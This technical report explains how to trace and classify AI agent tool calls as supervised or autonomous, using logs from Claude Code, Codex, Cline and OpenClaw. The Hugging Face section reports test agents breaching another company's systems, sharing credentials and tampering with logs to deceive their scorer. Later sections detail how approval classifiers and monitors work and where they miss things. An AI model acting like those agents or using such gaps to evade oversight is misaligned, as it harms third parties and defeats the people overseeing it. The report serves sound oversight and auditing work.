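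This is good evidence for the joins, since the published records contain the matching values and other teams can repeat the test. The logs show which agent sent the email, with which token and under whose authority. But they contain no prompts or tool calls, so they can't show whether the user had asked for the email. Anyone investigating a real case would also need the harness's records, and those would have to contain either Microsoft's token identifier or a request identifier that both sides had logged.

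### Where the chain breaks

Tracing most often fails when several people share an identity. Anthropic explains that when staff tag Claude in a Slack channel to give it work, Claude works under the organisation's shared identity, so the user fields don't identify the person who tagged it. The telemetry contains a session identifier from which an investigator can build the address of the session's transcript. The investigator can also check the channel's message history. The company should keep both the transcript and the message history for as long as the security logs, because otherwise an investigator can trace the problem only as far as the organisation.

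Applications that serve many customers have a similar problem, because Claude Code's identity fields describe the credential that the application uses to call Anthropic. Every customer's activity therefore appears under the same identity. The developer can fix this by attaching the customer's identity to each request. Employees who use Claude Code with a plain API key or through another cloud provider are identified only by session and installation, unless the company adds a name.

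Claude Code redacts the names of user-written workflows, including edited copies of its built-in ones, to `custom`. If the operations team has six such workflows, `workflow.run_id` will still group the events from one run, but the log won't show which workflow ran. The result that the workflow tool returns contains the same run identifier, so a saved transcript may identify the workflow. An administrator can also turn on detailed logging to record the names, but that exports command text and tool inputs too. A company that doesn't want those in its logs could record each run's identifier and workflow name in a separate table at launch.

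Subagents, agents that another agent starts for part of a task, are easier to follow if tracing is on. Claude Code places a subagent's steps under the tool call that started it, so the whole chain of delegation appears in one trace. Without tracing, the investigator depends mainly on the session and prompt identifiers for a subagent outside a workflow run, because it has no run identifier.

Even the prompt at the end of a chain may not have come from a person. Claude Code logs a `user_prompt` event both when someone submits a prompt and when it starts a turn by itself.

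### Messages labelled as the user's

Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, found a more misleading case of this in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. They installed one version on a virtual Linux computer, carried out a series of actions, and saved an image of the disk after each. Comparing consecutive images and reading the source code showed them which files each action had changed.

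OpenClaw stores each conversation in a transcript and gives every message a role, such as `user` or `assistant`, that describes its place in the conversation with the model. When the main agent starts a subagent, it writes the instructions, which appear in the subagent's transcript with the role `user`. Someone who reads only that transcript would reasonably conclude that the computer's owner had asked for whatever the subagent did.

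To correct this, the investigator has to find the parent. The main agent's transcript contains a `sessions_spawn` tool call with the assigned task and the new session's identifier. OpenClaw's session index may also record the parent in the `spawnedBy` field. If the cleanup settings have removed the subagent from the index, its transcript often remains on disk, and the investigator can still find it using the session identifier in the parent's tool call.

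In Dana's repair, a `user` message reading "give the finance group access to the export folder" could have come from `ops-agent` as it passed work to a storage subagent. The investigator would have to read `ops-agent`'s transcript to find Dana's request, which was only to fix the export.

Scheduled jobs leave records in several places. OpenClaw keeps a list of jobs and a history of each job's runs, and an investigator can use the history to find actions that no user message preceded. Some jobs run inside the main conversation and others in their own sessions, so the actions may be in either transcript. But when Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of tasks that it checks periodically. In the second case, the reminder isn't in the list of jobs, and the investigator needs an earlier copy of the task file.

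The assistant's runtime logs link a run identifier to the identifier of each tool call. If a call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. OpenClaw deletes these logs after 24 hours, and by default the separate register of subagents keeps each entry for only 60 minutes after it is created. Responders should copy both before reading the transcripts, which last much longer.

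The origin of some actions will remain uncertain even if every file is intact. OpenClaw doesn't save the full text the model was given when it chose an action, and its memory files may have changed since. Gruber and Hilgert therefore allow an investigator to class an action's origin as indeterminate. Their file locations apply to one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, and they didn't examine the computer's working memory or network traffic. The warning about roles probably applies more widely, because many harnesses use the same `user` label for any text they send to a model as a request.

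### What the IETF auditing draft would add

Most of these difficulties arise because each system chooses its own identifiers and passes few of them on. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a common structure. Every system involved in a task would write its own record, and all the records would share a trace identifier. There are four kinds:

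- interaction records, for prompts, replies, approvals and refusals
- action records, for the effect of a call on a tool or service
- delegation records, for one party giving authority to another
- authorisation transition records, for each change in what an agent may do

For the change that followed Dana's request, the file store might write this action record:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-88",
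  "trace_id": "trace-31",
  "parent_id": "int-07",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "ops-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "dana" },
  "action": { "target": "file-storage", "operation": "update_rule" },
  "delegation_chain": ["dana", "ops-agent"]
}
```

The `parent_id` field identifies the event that led to this one, here the interaction record containing Dana's request. An investigator could go from the changed rule to her request in one step, or search for the `trace_id` to find the records for the whole task. If a subagent had made the change, it would appear at the end of `delegation_chain`, and no one in the chain could remove or reorder the earlier names. The OpenClaw confusion would be much less likely because the instruction would come with a delegation record identifying the agent that gave it.

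The authorisation records would let an auditor reconstruct the agent's rights at any moment. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's samples show why this helps, though probably by accident. In two records with the same trace identifier, an agent uses the right to write to a calendar at 10:00, but a user's approval adds that right only at 10:02. In a real investigation, somebody would have to explain how the agent had the right before the user approved it.

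This is still an early individual draft that expires on 19 November 2026, and its field names are placeholders. Its text puts the person in `sub`, but its sample token puts the agent there. Delegated tokens already have this inconsistency, so a later version would need to resolve it.

The proposal also creates privacy risks. A shared trace identifier lets every service that handles a task connect the user's activity across the others, and the delegation chain reveals who took part. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque code when a request leaves the company, which would keep the names with the company's auditors. They acknowledge that the design can't help if a service's operator refuses to record what happened or all the operators involved collude.

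The draft allows the "user" in a run without people to be a program, so the chain for the scheduled 2:14 a.m. change might begin with the scheduler. The company would still need its own record of Tomas and the schedule's current owner.

### How OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to connect the breach at Hugging Face with OpenAI's test runs. OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates.

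| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent leaving messages for other agents on an internal software server and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals that agents have gained administrator control of the software server, and OpenAI takes it offline |
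| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

While investigating its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had used, and it contacted the company to have them replaced. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials, and that this was how OpenAI learned its agents were responsible.

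The credentials served as a correlation identifier because both companies knew them. They belonged to Hugging Face users, so the names on those accounts would have led its investigators to the wrong people. OpenAI had evidence that its agents held the credentials, but at first it didn't know they were connected to the disclosed breach. The link was discovered seven days after the breach ended, and only because one company contacted the other.

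Tracing activity to a particular agent was harder. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the software server by design, so OpenAI couldn't tell from the credential alone which workload had made a request. It removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. The agents also passed credentials to one another, so the agent that found a credential and the agent that used it could belong to different evaluations. OpenAI therefore attributes the activity by model, with most of it assigned to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

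An investigator could have wrongly linked the July breach to a similar episode in May, when agents in a different research workload also used Hugging Face credentials and created a repository there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the two.

Poor tracing explains only part of the delay. In June, more than three weeks before OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, responders correctly traced the first alert to the evaluation and its message board, but they let the evaluation continue. After the July alert, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how much the agents' messages to one another mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

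OpenAI's account has had some outside checking. In a July update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) reported that the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the agents had done in both companies' networks. It also brought in METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. They state that, apart from any redactions noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

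Their report mainly covers why and how the agents worked together, so it supports the attribution but is not a second forensic investigation of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also limited the report's scope. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, although the web version by Wijk and colleagues gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods leave out the events of May and how OpenAI reached its conclusion on 20 July.

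In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, each in its own isolated environment. He adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to deceive the program that scored their work. Hugging Face's own records are therefore an important check on the logs from the agents' environment.

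## How logs tell supervised from autonomous tool use

Tracing a change back to Dana's request or to a schedule shows how the work began, but not whether a person approved the tool call that made the change. Many harnesses record this in a decision source field, but vendors define its values differently, and a value containing the word "user" doesn't always mean that a person answered a permission prompt for that call.

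### Four meanings of "autonomous"

People may call an agent autonomous because no person started its work, it uses its own authority, no person decided on a particular tool call, or nobody was there to stop it. A single change to the storage rule can be autonomous in some of these senses but not in others.

| Situation | Who started the work | Whose authority the call uses | Who or what decided on the call | Who could interrupt |
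|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana asks for a repair and allows the change when the harness asks her | Dana | Dana's | Dana | Dana |
| Dana asks for a repair and goes to lunch, and a saved rule allows the change | Dana | Dana's | A saved rule | Nobody |
| A nightly job uses a token issued on Dana's behalf | A schedule | Dana's | A saved rule | Nobody |
| A nightly job uses the agent's own identity and waits for the on-call engineer to allow each change | A schedule | The agent's | The on-call engineer | The on-call engineer |

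The identity provider's log is misleading about both nightly jobs. Dana was asleep when one job ran with her token, but the log makes it look like work she was doing (in Entra, it could appear as an on-behalf-of sign-in). An engineer decided on every change in the other job, which looks unattended because it ran under its own identity.

Whether a call is supervised or autonomous depends only on who or what decided to allow it. The other columns still matter to an investigation. For example, if Dana was watching while a saved rule allowed the change, the call was autonomous, but she had a chance to stop it.

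Each column needs its own evidence. The scheduler's records or the first prompt can show who started the work. Claude Code can also add an `app.entrypoint` field, which is off by default. The values Anthropic lists for it include `cli` and `sdk-py`, so the field can distinguish a terminal session from one that a Python program launched. The token shows whose authority the call used.

A person's presence is the hardest to establish, because no field records it directly. Anthropic separates a session's active time into keyboard use and the program's own processing. Keyboard time suggests that somebody was there during the session, but not necessarily at the moment of a given call. The *OpenTelemetry Events Reference* for Cline, an open-source coding agent, lists an event for a user intervening in a running terminal command. If these signs are missing, somebody may still have been watching without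 touching anything.

### What Claude Code records about a decision

Claude Code logs a `tool_decision` event when it accepts or rejects a tool call, and the event's `source` field records where the decision came from. Some values mean different things depending on how the session runs. Developers can build Claude Code into their own programs with the Agent SDK toolkit, or start a non-interactive run with the `-p` option. The table uses Anthropic's definitions.

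| `source` | In an interactive terminal session | In an Agent SDK or `-p` session |
|---|---|---|
| `config` | Claude Code decided without asking anyone | The same |
| `hook` | A hook returned the decision | The same |
| `user_temporary` | The user allowed this call, or allowed file reads or edits for the rest of the session | That choice, or a later call that it covers |
| `user_permanent` | The user allowed this call and saved a rule for similar ones | That choice, or a later call that matches the rule |
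| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the question without answering | The same, or someone interrupted the run while a request was pending |
| `user_reject` | The user refused | That refusal, or a call that matches a deny rule in the user's settings |

Suppose Dana chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" for the database tool on Monday, and on Tuesday the agent uses the tool again without Claude Code asking her. Tuesday's event has the source `config` in an interactive session, but `user_permanent` in a `-p` run, as if she had just answered. Anthropic also applies the Agent SDK definitions to Cowork, although an analyst might expect the interactive ones because people use Cowork through a desktop app.

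A decision with the source `config` may have come from project settings, the user's own rules, company policy, command-line options, the permission mode, an automated reviewer, a grant from earlier in the session, or the fact that the tool is harmless. No person decided on the call itself in any of these cases, so an accepted call with this source is autonomous.

A rejected call with `config` is less clear, because Claude Code also logs `config` when the permission request fails, for instance when the program that should answer it returns an invalid response. Versions before 2.1.216 logged these failures as `user_reject`, so old logs may contain `user_reject` entries for calls that no person rejected.

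An investigator usually needs to know which of the sources behind `config` applied, because the fix depends on it. An administrator has to change a company policy, while Dana can delete a permission she saved herself. For a short time, Claude Code exported some of this detail in a separate `safety_event`, which included the settings source of the rule involved and whether a person's approval covered one call or the whole session. The event didn't cover every call. Claude Code has not sent it since version 2.1.312, and no setting restores it.

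Companies can recover part of the answer by keeping dated copies of their settings. Claude Code can also export an outline of the centrally managed settings each session used, with most text removed, and a hash that shows which machines ran the same policy. The export doesn't include rules that employees saved for themselves.

### Automatic approval and permission modes

On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an automated reviewer makes many of the decisions a person would otherwise make. According to the documentation quoted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a separate classifier model reads the conversation before an action runs. It blocks actions that go beyond the task, target infrastructure it doesn't recognise as trusted, or seem to result from hostile content the agent has read.

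According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used auto mode since 14 August unless the user had set a different default. Enterprise customers still have to opt in. When auto mode is on, a person rarely decides on a tool call.

The classifier doesn't see every call, and the order of the checks affects what the log contains.

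1. Deny rules and explicit ask rules come first. Anthropic notes that they still block the call or prompt the user in auto mode.
2. Claude Code then allows calls to a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and calls that match the user's own allow rules. Anthropic reports that most actions pass at this stage. On entering auto mode, Claude Code drops allow rules known to permit arbitrary code, so a broad rule in Dana's settings may not have applied.
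3. The classifier reviews calls that the earlier checks haven't settled.
4. After repeated blocks, Claude Code asks the user. If a `-p` run has no way to ask anyone, it denies the call.

All automatic decisions in this sequence have the source `config`. Claude Code version 2.1.301 added a `classifier_verdict` field to separate the classifier's decisions from the rest.

| `classifier_verdict` | What happened | Did the call run? |
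|---|---|---|
| `allow` | The classifier approved the call | Yes, if nothing else stopped it |
| `block` | The classifier blocked the call, or its check failed partway | No |
| `no_verdict` | The check finished without a usable answer | No |
| `unavailable` | The check couldn't run or finish | No |

A denial marked `no_verdict` or `unavailable` isn't evidence that the agent tried something dangerous. Even a sudden rise in `block` may come from a partial outage. If the company logs tool details, a real block may include the name of the built-in rule that triggered it, such as `data_exfiltration`.

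The same version of Claude Code added the permission mode, which generally sets how it asks for permission, to each decision. For example, `default` is manual mode, `auto` uses the classifier, and `bypassPermissions` skips most permission prompts. The field records the mode when the permission check began. For a subagent, it records the subagent's own mode, which may differ from the one Dana sees in her session.

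When the permission mode changes, Claude Code logs a `permission_mode_changed` event with the old mode, the new one and often the trigger. The trigger `shift_tab` means somebody pressed a key combination, which is modest evidence that a person was present. Some changes, including those a program makes through the SDK, have no trigger. In older logs, an analyst can use these events to work out the mode for each tool call. The analyst also needs to know the starting mode, because a session that started in `bypassPermissions` and stayed there would leave no change event.

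### Codex and Cline

Since a code change of 19 March 2026, OpenAI's Codex has logged approvals from its automated reviewer, Guardian, as `automated_reviewer` (OpenAI, *codex-otel*, 2026). Direct approvals by a user kept the value `user`, and approvals from configuration kept `config`. Earlier versions had no separate value for Guardian's approvals, so if `automated_reviewer` first appears in a company's logs in late March, that doesn't show the company started using Guardian then.

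Cline's `task.tool_used` event has a yes-or-no field, `auto_approved`, that records whether a tool call was approved automatically. In Cline's sample record, the field is `false` for a file write. A value of `true` doesn't show whether a saved permission or a general setting allowed the call. Cline also logs when somebody turns on YOLO mode, its setting for running without approval prompts, which explains some of these calls. It replaces user identifiers with anonymous tokens, so a company has to match the token to an employee before it can count a call marked `false` as supervised.

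| What decided on the call | Claude Code | Codex | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule or setting | `config` | `config` | `auto_approved: true` |
| A person, for this call | `user_temporary` or `user_permanent` | `user` | `auto_approved: false` |
| A person's earlier permission | `config`, or a `user_` value outside interactive sessions | No separate source value | `auto_approved: true` |
| An automated reviewer | `config` with the verdict `allow` | `automated_reviewer` | No separate value |

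A company that uses all three products can't separate supervised from autonomous calls by searching its central log for one value. A query that treats `config` as automatic and everything else as human would count all of Guardian's approvals of Codex calls as human decisions. The company should convert each product's records to common labels and keep the original values beside them, because a later software version may change what those values mean.

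### A classification procedure

Five labels are enough for classifying tool calls. *Rule* means a setting, policy or permission mode allowed the call. *Person once* means a person decided on that particular call. *Standing approval* means a person's earlier permission covered it, and *automated reviewer* means a separate model allowed it. *Unknown* means the records don't show whether a person decided.

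An analyst can assign them as follows:

1. Find the decision and the result for the call, using its call identifier. If the harness rejected the call, count it separately, because a call that never ran is neither supervised nor autonomous.
2. Note the product, its version and whether the session was interactive.
3. If the record contains `automated_reviewer` or the verdict `allow`, choose *automated reviewer*.
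4. If the source is `hook`, read the hook's own log. Choose *person once* if it shows that a person answered, *rule* if a fixed script did, and *automated reviewer* if a model did. Without that log, choose *unknown*.
5. If the source contains `user` and the session was an interactive Claude Code session, choose *person once*. For an SDK, `-p` or Cowork session, look for evidence that someone answered this request. If an earlier permission covered the call instead, choose *standing approval*. If the records support neither, choose *unknown*.
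6. If the source is `config` with no verdict, look for an earlier choice by the user that covers the call. If there is one, and no other rule accounts for the decision, choose *standing approval*. Otherwise, choose *rule*.
7. For every *person once*, identify the person. If the account is shared and no other record identifies who answered, change the label to *unknown*.
8. Class *person once* as supervised, and *rule*, *standing approval* and *automated reviewer* as autonomous. Leave *unknown* in a class of its own.

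Step 5 needs evidence from outside the decision event. If tracing is on, Claude Code records how long each call waited for permission, and a call that matched a saved rule should show almost no wait. A company can also log permission requests with the `PermissionRequest` hook. Anthropic says this hook runs when a tool call needs a permission decision, so its log should help separate new requests from calls that a saved rule covered. In programs built on the SDK, the developer's own code can answer the request, either by showing it to a person or by returning "yes" without asking anyone, and only that code's own log can show which happened.

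In step 6, the analyst sometimes can't tell whether a company rule or an employee's saved permission allowed the call. The call is autonomous either way, so the analyst can list both labels in the file as possible. *Unknown* is for calls where it isn't clear whether a person decided.

Keeping *unknown* as a separate category avoids two errors. A company that counts unknown calls as supervised makes its oversight look better than the evidence supports, and one that counts them as autonomous may blame an agent for something an employee approved.

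### The six calls

Suppose `ops-agent` runs on Claude Code. Dana used an interactive session in auto mode, and the scheduled change came from a `-p` run. The harness log has these decisions, simplified here:

```
1  read_job_log         accept  source=config           mode=auto
2  query_customers      accept  source=config           mode=auto
3  edit_export_script   accept  source=config           mode=auto  verdict=allow
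4  set_storage_rule     accept  source=user_temporary   mode=auto
5  rerun_job            accept  source=hook             mode=auto
6  set_storage_rule     accept  source=user_permanent   mode=default
```

| Call | Further evidence | Label | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the job log | The file-reading tool is on the built-in list of harmless tools | Rule | Autonomous |
| 2. Queries the customer database | Dana chose "don't ask again" for this tool three weeks earlier, and no company rule allows it | Standing approval | Autonomous |
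| 3. Edits the export script | The classifier returned `allow` | Automated reviewer | Autonomous |
| 4. Widens the storage rule | Dana's settings require a prompt for storage changes | Person once | Supervised |
| 5. Reruns the job | The hook contacted an approval service that kept no record | Unknown | Unknown |
| 6. Widens the storage rule at night | The run had no means of asking anyone, and its settings contain a saved permission for the tool | Standing approval | Autonomous |

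Of the six calls, one was supervised, four were autonomous, and one is unknown. The number of supervised calls is therefore one or two, and a report should give that range instead of a single percentage.

Dana was at her desk for the first five calls but decided on at most two of them. Because she had asked for the repair, she might sincerely say that she had supervised all of it. The log supports that claim only for the storage rule, where the ask rule in her settings made Claude Code stop even though auto mode was on.

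The file store's entries for the two changes look similar, but Dana allowed the first when the harness prompted her, and a saved permission allowed the second. Anyone who searched for `user_` values would have classed both as human decisions, because the second came from a `-p` run. The investigator still has to find out who saved that permission, perhaps from an earlier copy of the settings file.

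Identifying the tool used in call 2 depends on a logging setting the company chose in advance. By default, Claude Code replaces the name of any tool from a user-configured MCP server with `mcp_tool`. If tool details had been off, a reader of the log could tell that Dana had once saved a permission for a tool from such a server, but not that it was the database tool.

The `hook` label in call 5 needs separate treatment because it doesn't show whether a person made the decision. Claude Code hooks can run a command, send a web request, call an MCP tool or consult a model. A web request might reach an on-call engineer's phone or a service that approves every job during office hours. The harness logs how long its hooks took, but a 40-second delay could mean either that an engineer was reading the request or that the service was slow. The approval service should log the call identifier, the answer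 and the name of whoever gave it, so that future calls can be classified.

### Common misreadings

The decision on call 5 cannot be classified as auto-approved or user-approved until somebody finds the hook's log. Readers of these logs tend to expect just those two categories. Niemi, for example, summarises Claude Code's decision event as "auto-approved vs user-approved", which is a useful description for someone setting up a log system.

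The name on an event can also mislead. Dana's email address appears on call 3 because it was her session, but the classifier made the decision. The address doesn't show that she saw the edit.

A `user_prompt` event doesn't prove that a person started the work. The `UserPromptSubmit` hook doesn't prove it either, because it also runs on turns that Claude Code starts by itself. For a scheduled run, the scheduler's own record is better evidence.

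Some summary figures have the same problem. Claude Code counts accepted and rejected file edits. Anthropic describes this metric as a count of the user's decisions, but its source field can contain `config`, so a dashboard that shows every accepted edit as reviewed by a human would be wrong. It should at least split the total by source.

A missing verdict can be misleading too. If an administrator lowers the limit on how many fields an event may contain, the logging software drops some of them, and a call that the classifier allowed can then look like one that a rule allowed. From version 2.1.302, the software drops the permission mode before the verdict, so an event from that version or later that still contains its mode hasn't lost its verdict this way.

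The most serious fault would be for decision events to be missing. A user reported on GitHub that Claude Code logged the results of tool calls but never the decisions in `-p` runs, although it logged both in interactive sessions. Anthropic now describes specific decision events that `-p` runs should produce. This suggests the events work but doesn't prove the fault was fixed, because the user had already cited the documentation as evidence that the events should appear.

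Without decision events, an analyst could still classify many calls that ran, because result events contain their own decision source. The analyst might not be able to tell the classifier's approvals from a rule's, because Anthropic documents the verdict as part of the decision event. Rejected calls produce no result event, so they would leave neither record. An unattended agent could repeatedly try to open the billing files, fail each time, and leave no sign of it in these events.

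A company can check how its version of the agent logs these decisions by running six test calls: one that a rule allows, one that a person allows once, one that matches a saved permission, one that goes to the classifier, one that a hook decides and one that a deny rule blocks. The tester repeats the calls in a `-p` run, leaving out the one that needs a person if the run can't ask anyone, and compares the log with how each call was actually decided. The company should repeat the test after updates, since the `source` values, the verdict field and the safety event have all changed between versions.

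## What an approval shows about supervision

Dana approved the first change to the storage rule when the harness prompted her, so that call counts as supervised. The log records her answer, but not whether she read the new rule or whether the prompt included enough information for her to judge it.

People who approve many permission prompts may stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The post reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic put the rate at 97%. Anthropic gives no sample or period for either figure, so the increase may not mean that users became less careful.

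### What a 93% approval rate can mean

Careless reviewers approve nearly everything, but so do careful reviewers whose agents mostly ask for harmless things. Let h be the share of requests that a reviewer ought to refuse, c the share of those that she does refuse, and f the share of acceptable requests that she refuses anyway. Then:

approval rate = 1 − hc − (1 − h)f

Very different values of h, c and f can produce the same approval rate. In this invented example, each reviewer answers 1,000 requests and approves 930.

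| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Harmful ones refused | Harmless ones refused | Harmful ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a risky agent | 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive, with a risky agent | 70 | 5 | 65 | 65 |
| Careful, with a safe agent | 5 | 5 | 65 | 0 |

The inattentive reviewer refuses 7% of requests at random. The careful reviewer with a safe agent refuses 65 harmless requests because she would rather do the work another way. An auditor would have to examine the approvals to tell the two reviewers apart, because each refused five harmful requests and 65 harmless ones.

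Anthropic suspects that many users approve permission requests by reflex, and it points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people push back when they have something worth reading. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers a different design, so the gap doesn't show how many dangerous commands people miss.

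### Decision times, planted requests and reversals

Decision times are the easiest additional evidence to get, because a harness with tracing on already records how long each call waited for permission. If Dana answered within a second, she can hardly have read a rule that admits twelve accounts. A long wait proves less, since she may have been away from her desk. Patterns over many prompts are more useful than single times. If staff approve 40-line scripts as quickly as one-word commands, they probably aren't reading the scripts.

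Planted requests measure c directly. The company occasionally shows a reviewer a request she should refuse, and makes sure nothing dangerous runs if she approves it.

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that auto mode allowed, which leaves 110 that both allowed.

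The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence so far of approval fatigue in people supervising agents, though people who get through 50 prompts may also tend to click faster.

The 13.6% probably understates how careful an engineer would be with her own production systems, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the product refused in this test. Without those figures, the catch rates are hard to judge, since a reviewer who blocks everything would catch 100%. Still, an employer who assumes that its own staff catch most dangerous requests has a reason to check. The check will take many planted requests, because a team that refuses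 10 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Later reversals are a third source. If somebody undoes an approved change within a few days, the approver may have missed a problem. But people also undo changes for unrelated reasons, and they leave harmful changes in place when they haven't noticed the damage.

Researchers can collect more than an employer reasonably could. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people programming with AI, records task outcomes, activity in the software, eye movements, physiological signals and repeated self-reports. It uses several measures because participants in an earlier, smaller study described very different signs of reduced oversight. Those participants also often decided whether to check further based on whether the result visibly worked, so the main experiment includes some incorrect solutions that fail visibly and some that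 don't. Dana's repair is the second kind, because the export would run normally even with the billing files open to too many people.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Approval rates leave out tool calls that never produced an approval prompt. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the share passes 40% by the time a user has had about 750 sessions. The study covered millions of interactions through Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

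Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to the same report. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The figures fit this explanation but don't establish it, because an agent that never stops to ask does more in each turn, giving even an equally watchful user more occasions to interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks.

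People also give up prompts through their settings. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules covering programs, such as Python, that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips most permission prompts.

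*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which combines interviews with a survey of software practitioners, finds that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, time, and tiredness. Two approvals from the same engineer on the same day may therefore deserve different weight.

An approval may not require any action. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did tasks on manipulative web pages by themselves and also oversaw an agent doing them. Letting the agent's playback continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. This works in an experiment where researchers can watch the participants, but in a company's log, an approval given by doing nothing looks the same whether the supervisor was watching closely or had left the room.

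### What the prompt leaves out

A person who reads an approval prompt carefully may still lack the information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script. Because the study covers only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often approving such prompts causes no harm.

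In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this missing information matters. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer who sees only the request and command cannot tell the two apart.

Caper, the paper's own system, runs each proposed command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a reviewing model a summary of the changes. Caper keeps the result if the model approves and restores the earlier state if it doesn't. With the summary, the model blocked 1.0% of the safe versions of the dangerous tasks, down from 61.8% without it. The share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm also fell, from 17.6% to 7.8%.

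The reviewer in this experiment was a model, but a person looking at the same two prompts would have the same problem. A company can therefore improve its approvals by changing what the prompt contains. For the storage rule, that could mean listing the twelve accounts that would gain access. Running the command first is harder here, because Caper can undo changes only inside its isolated copy, and the file store is a separate service.

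### How an automated reviewer decides

Codex has two older settings. One asks the user about every action that crosses a set boundary, and the other, Full Access, removes the boundary. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which keeps the boundary and has a separate agent answer the requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation sets out the process:

1. The main agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can typically read files, edit files in chosen folders and run local commands. Actions that stay inside run without review.
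2. An action that would cross the boundary produces a request. Examples are a command that needs wider permissions, a blocked network connection, an edit outside the chosen folders, a call to an outside tool whose settings require approval, and a visit to a new website.
3. Codex sends the reviewer the exact request and a shortened transcript, which usually includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their results. The reviewer doesn't see the main model's hidden reasoning. It can look things up without changing anything, but rarely does.
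4. The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason. It can allow a risky action that the user explicitly asked for. It can't enlarge the sandbox.
5. After a denial, the main agent receives the reason, along with an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It must find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the turn.
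6. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which sees the user's approval but may still refuse if policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The user is involved only at steps 5 and 6, after a refusal. If the reviewer wrongly allows an action, the user never sees a request.

Claude Code's auto mode allows edits to files inside the project folder without sending them to a classifier, because the user can review them later through version control. It generally sends shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools to the classifier.

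Anthropic's classifier receives less information than OpenAI's reviewer. It gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile text in a file can't reach it directly. But the classifier also lacks context. If the agent proposes to change a folder that Dana never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a job log or made it up. Anthropic tested a version that included the missing text, and it performed worse on examples of agents exceeding their instructions.

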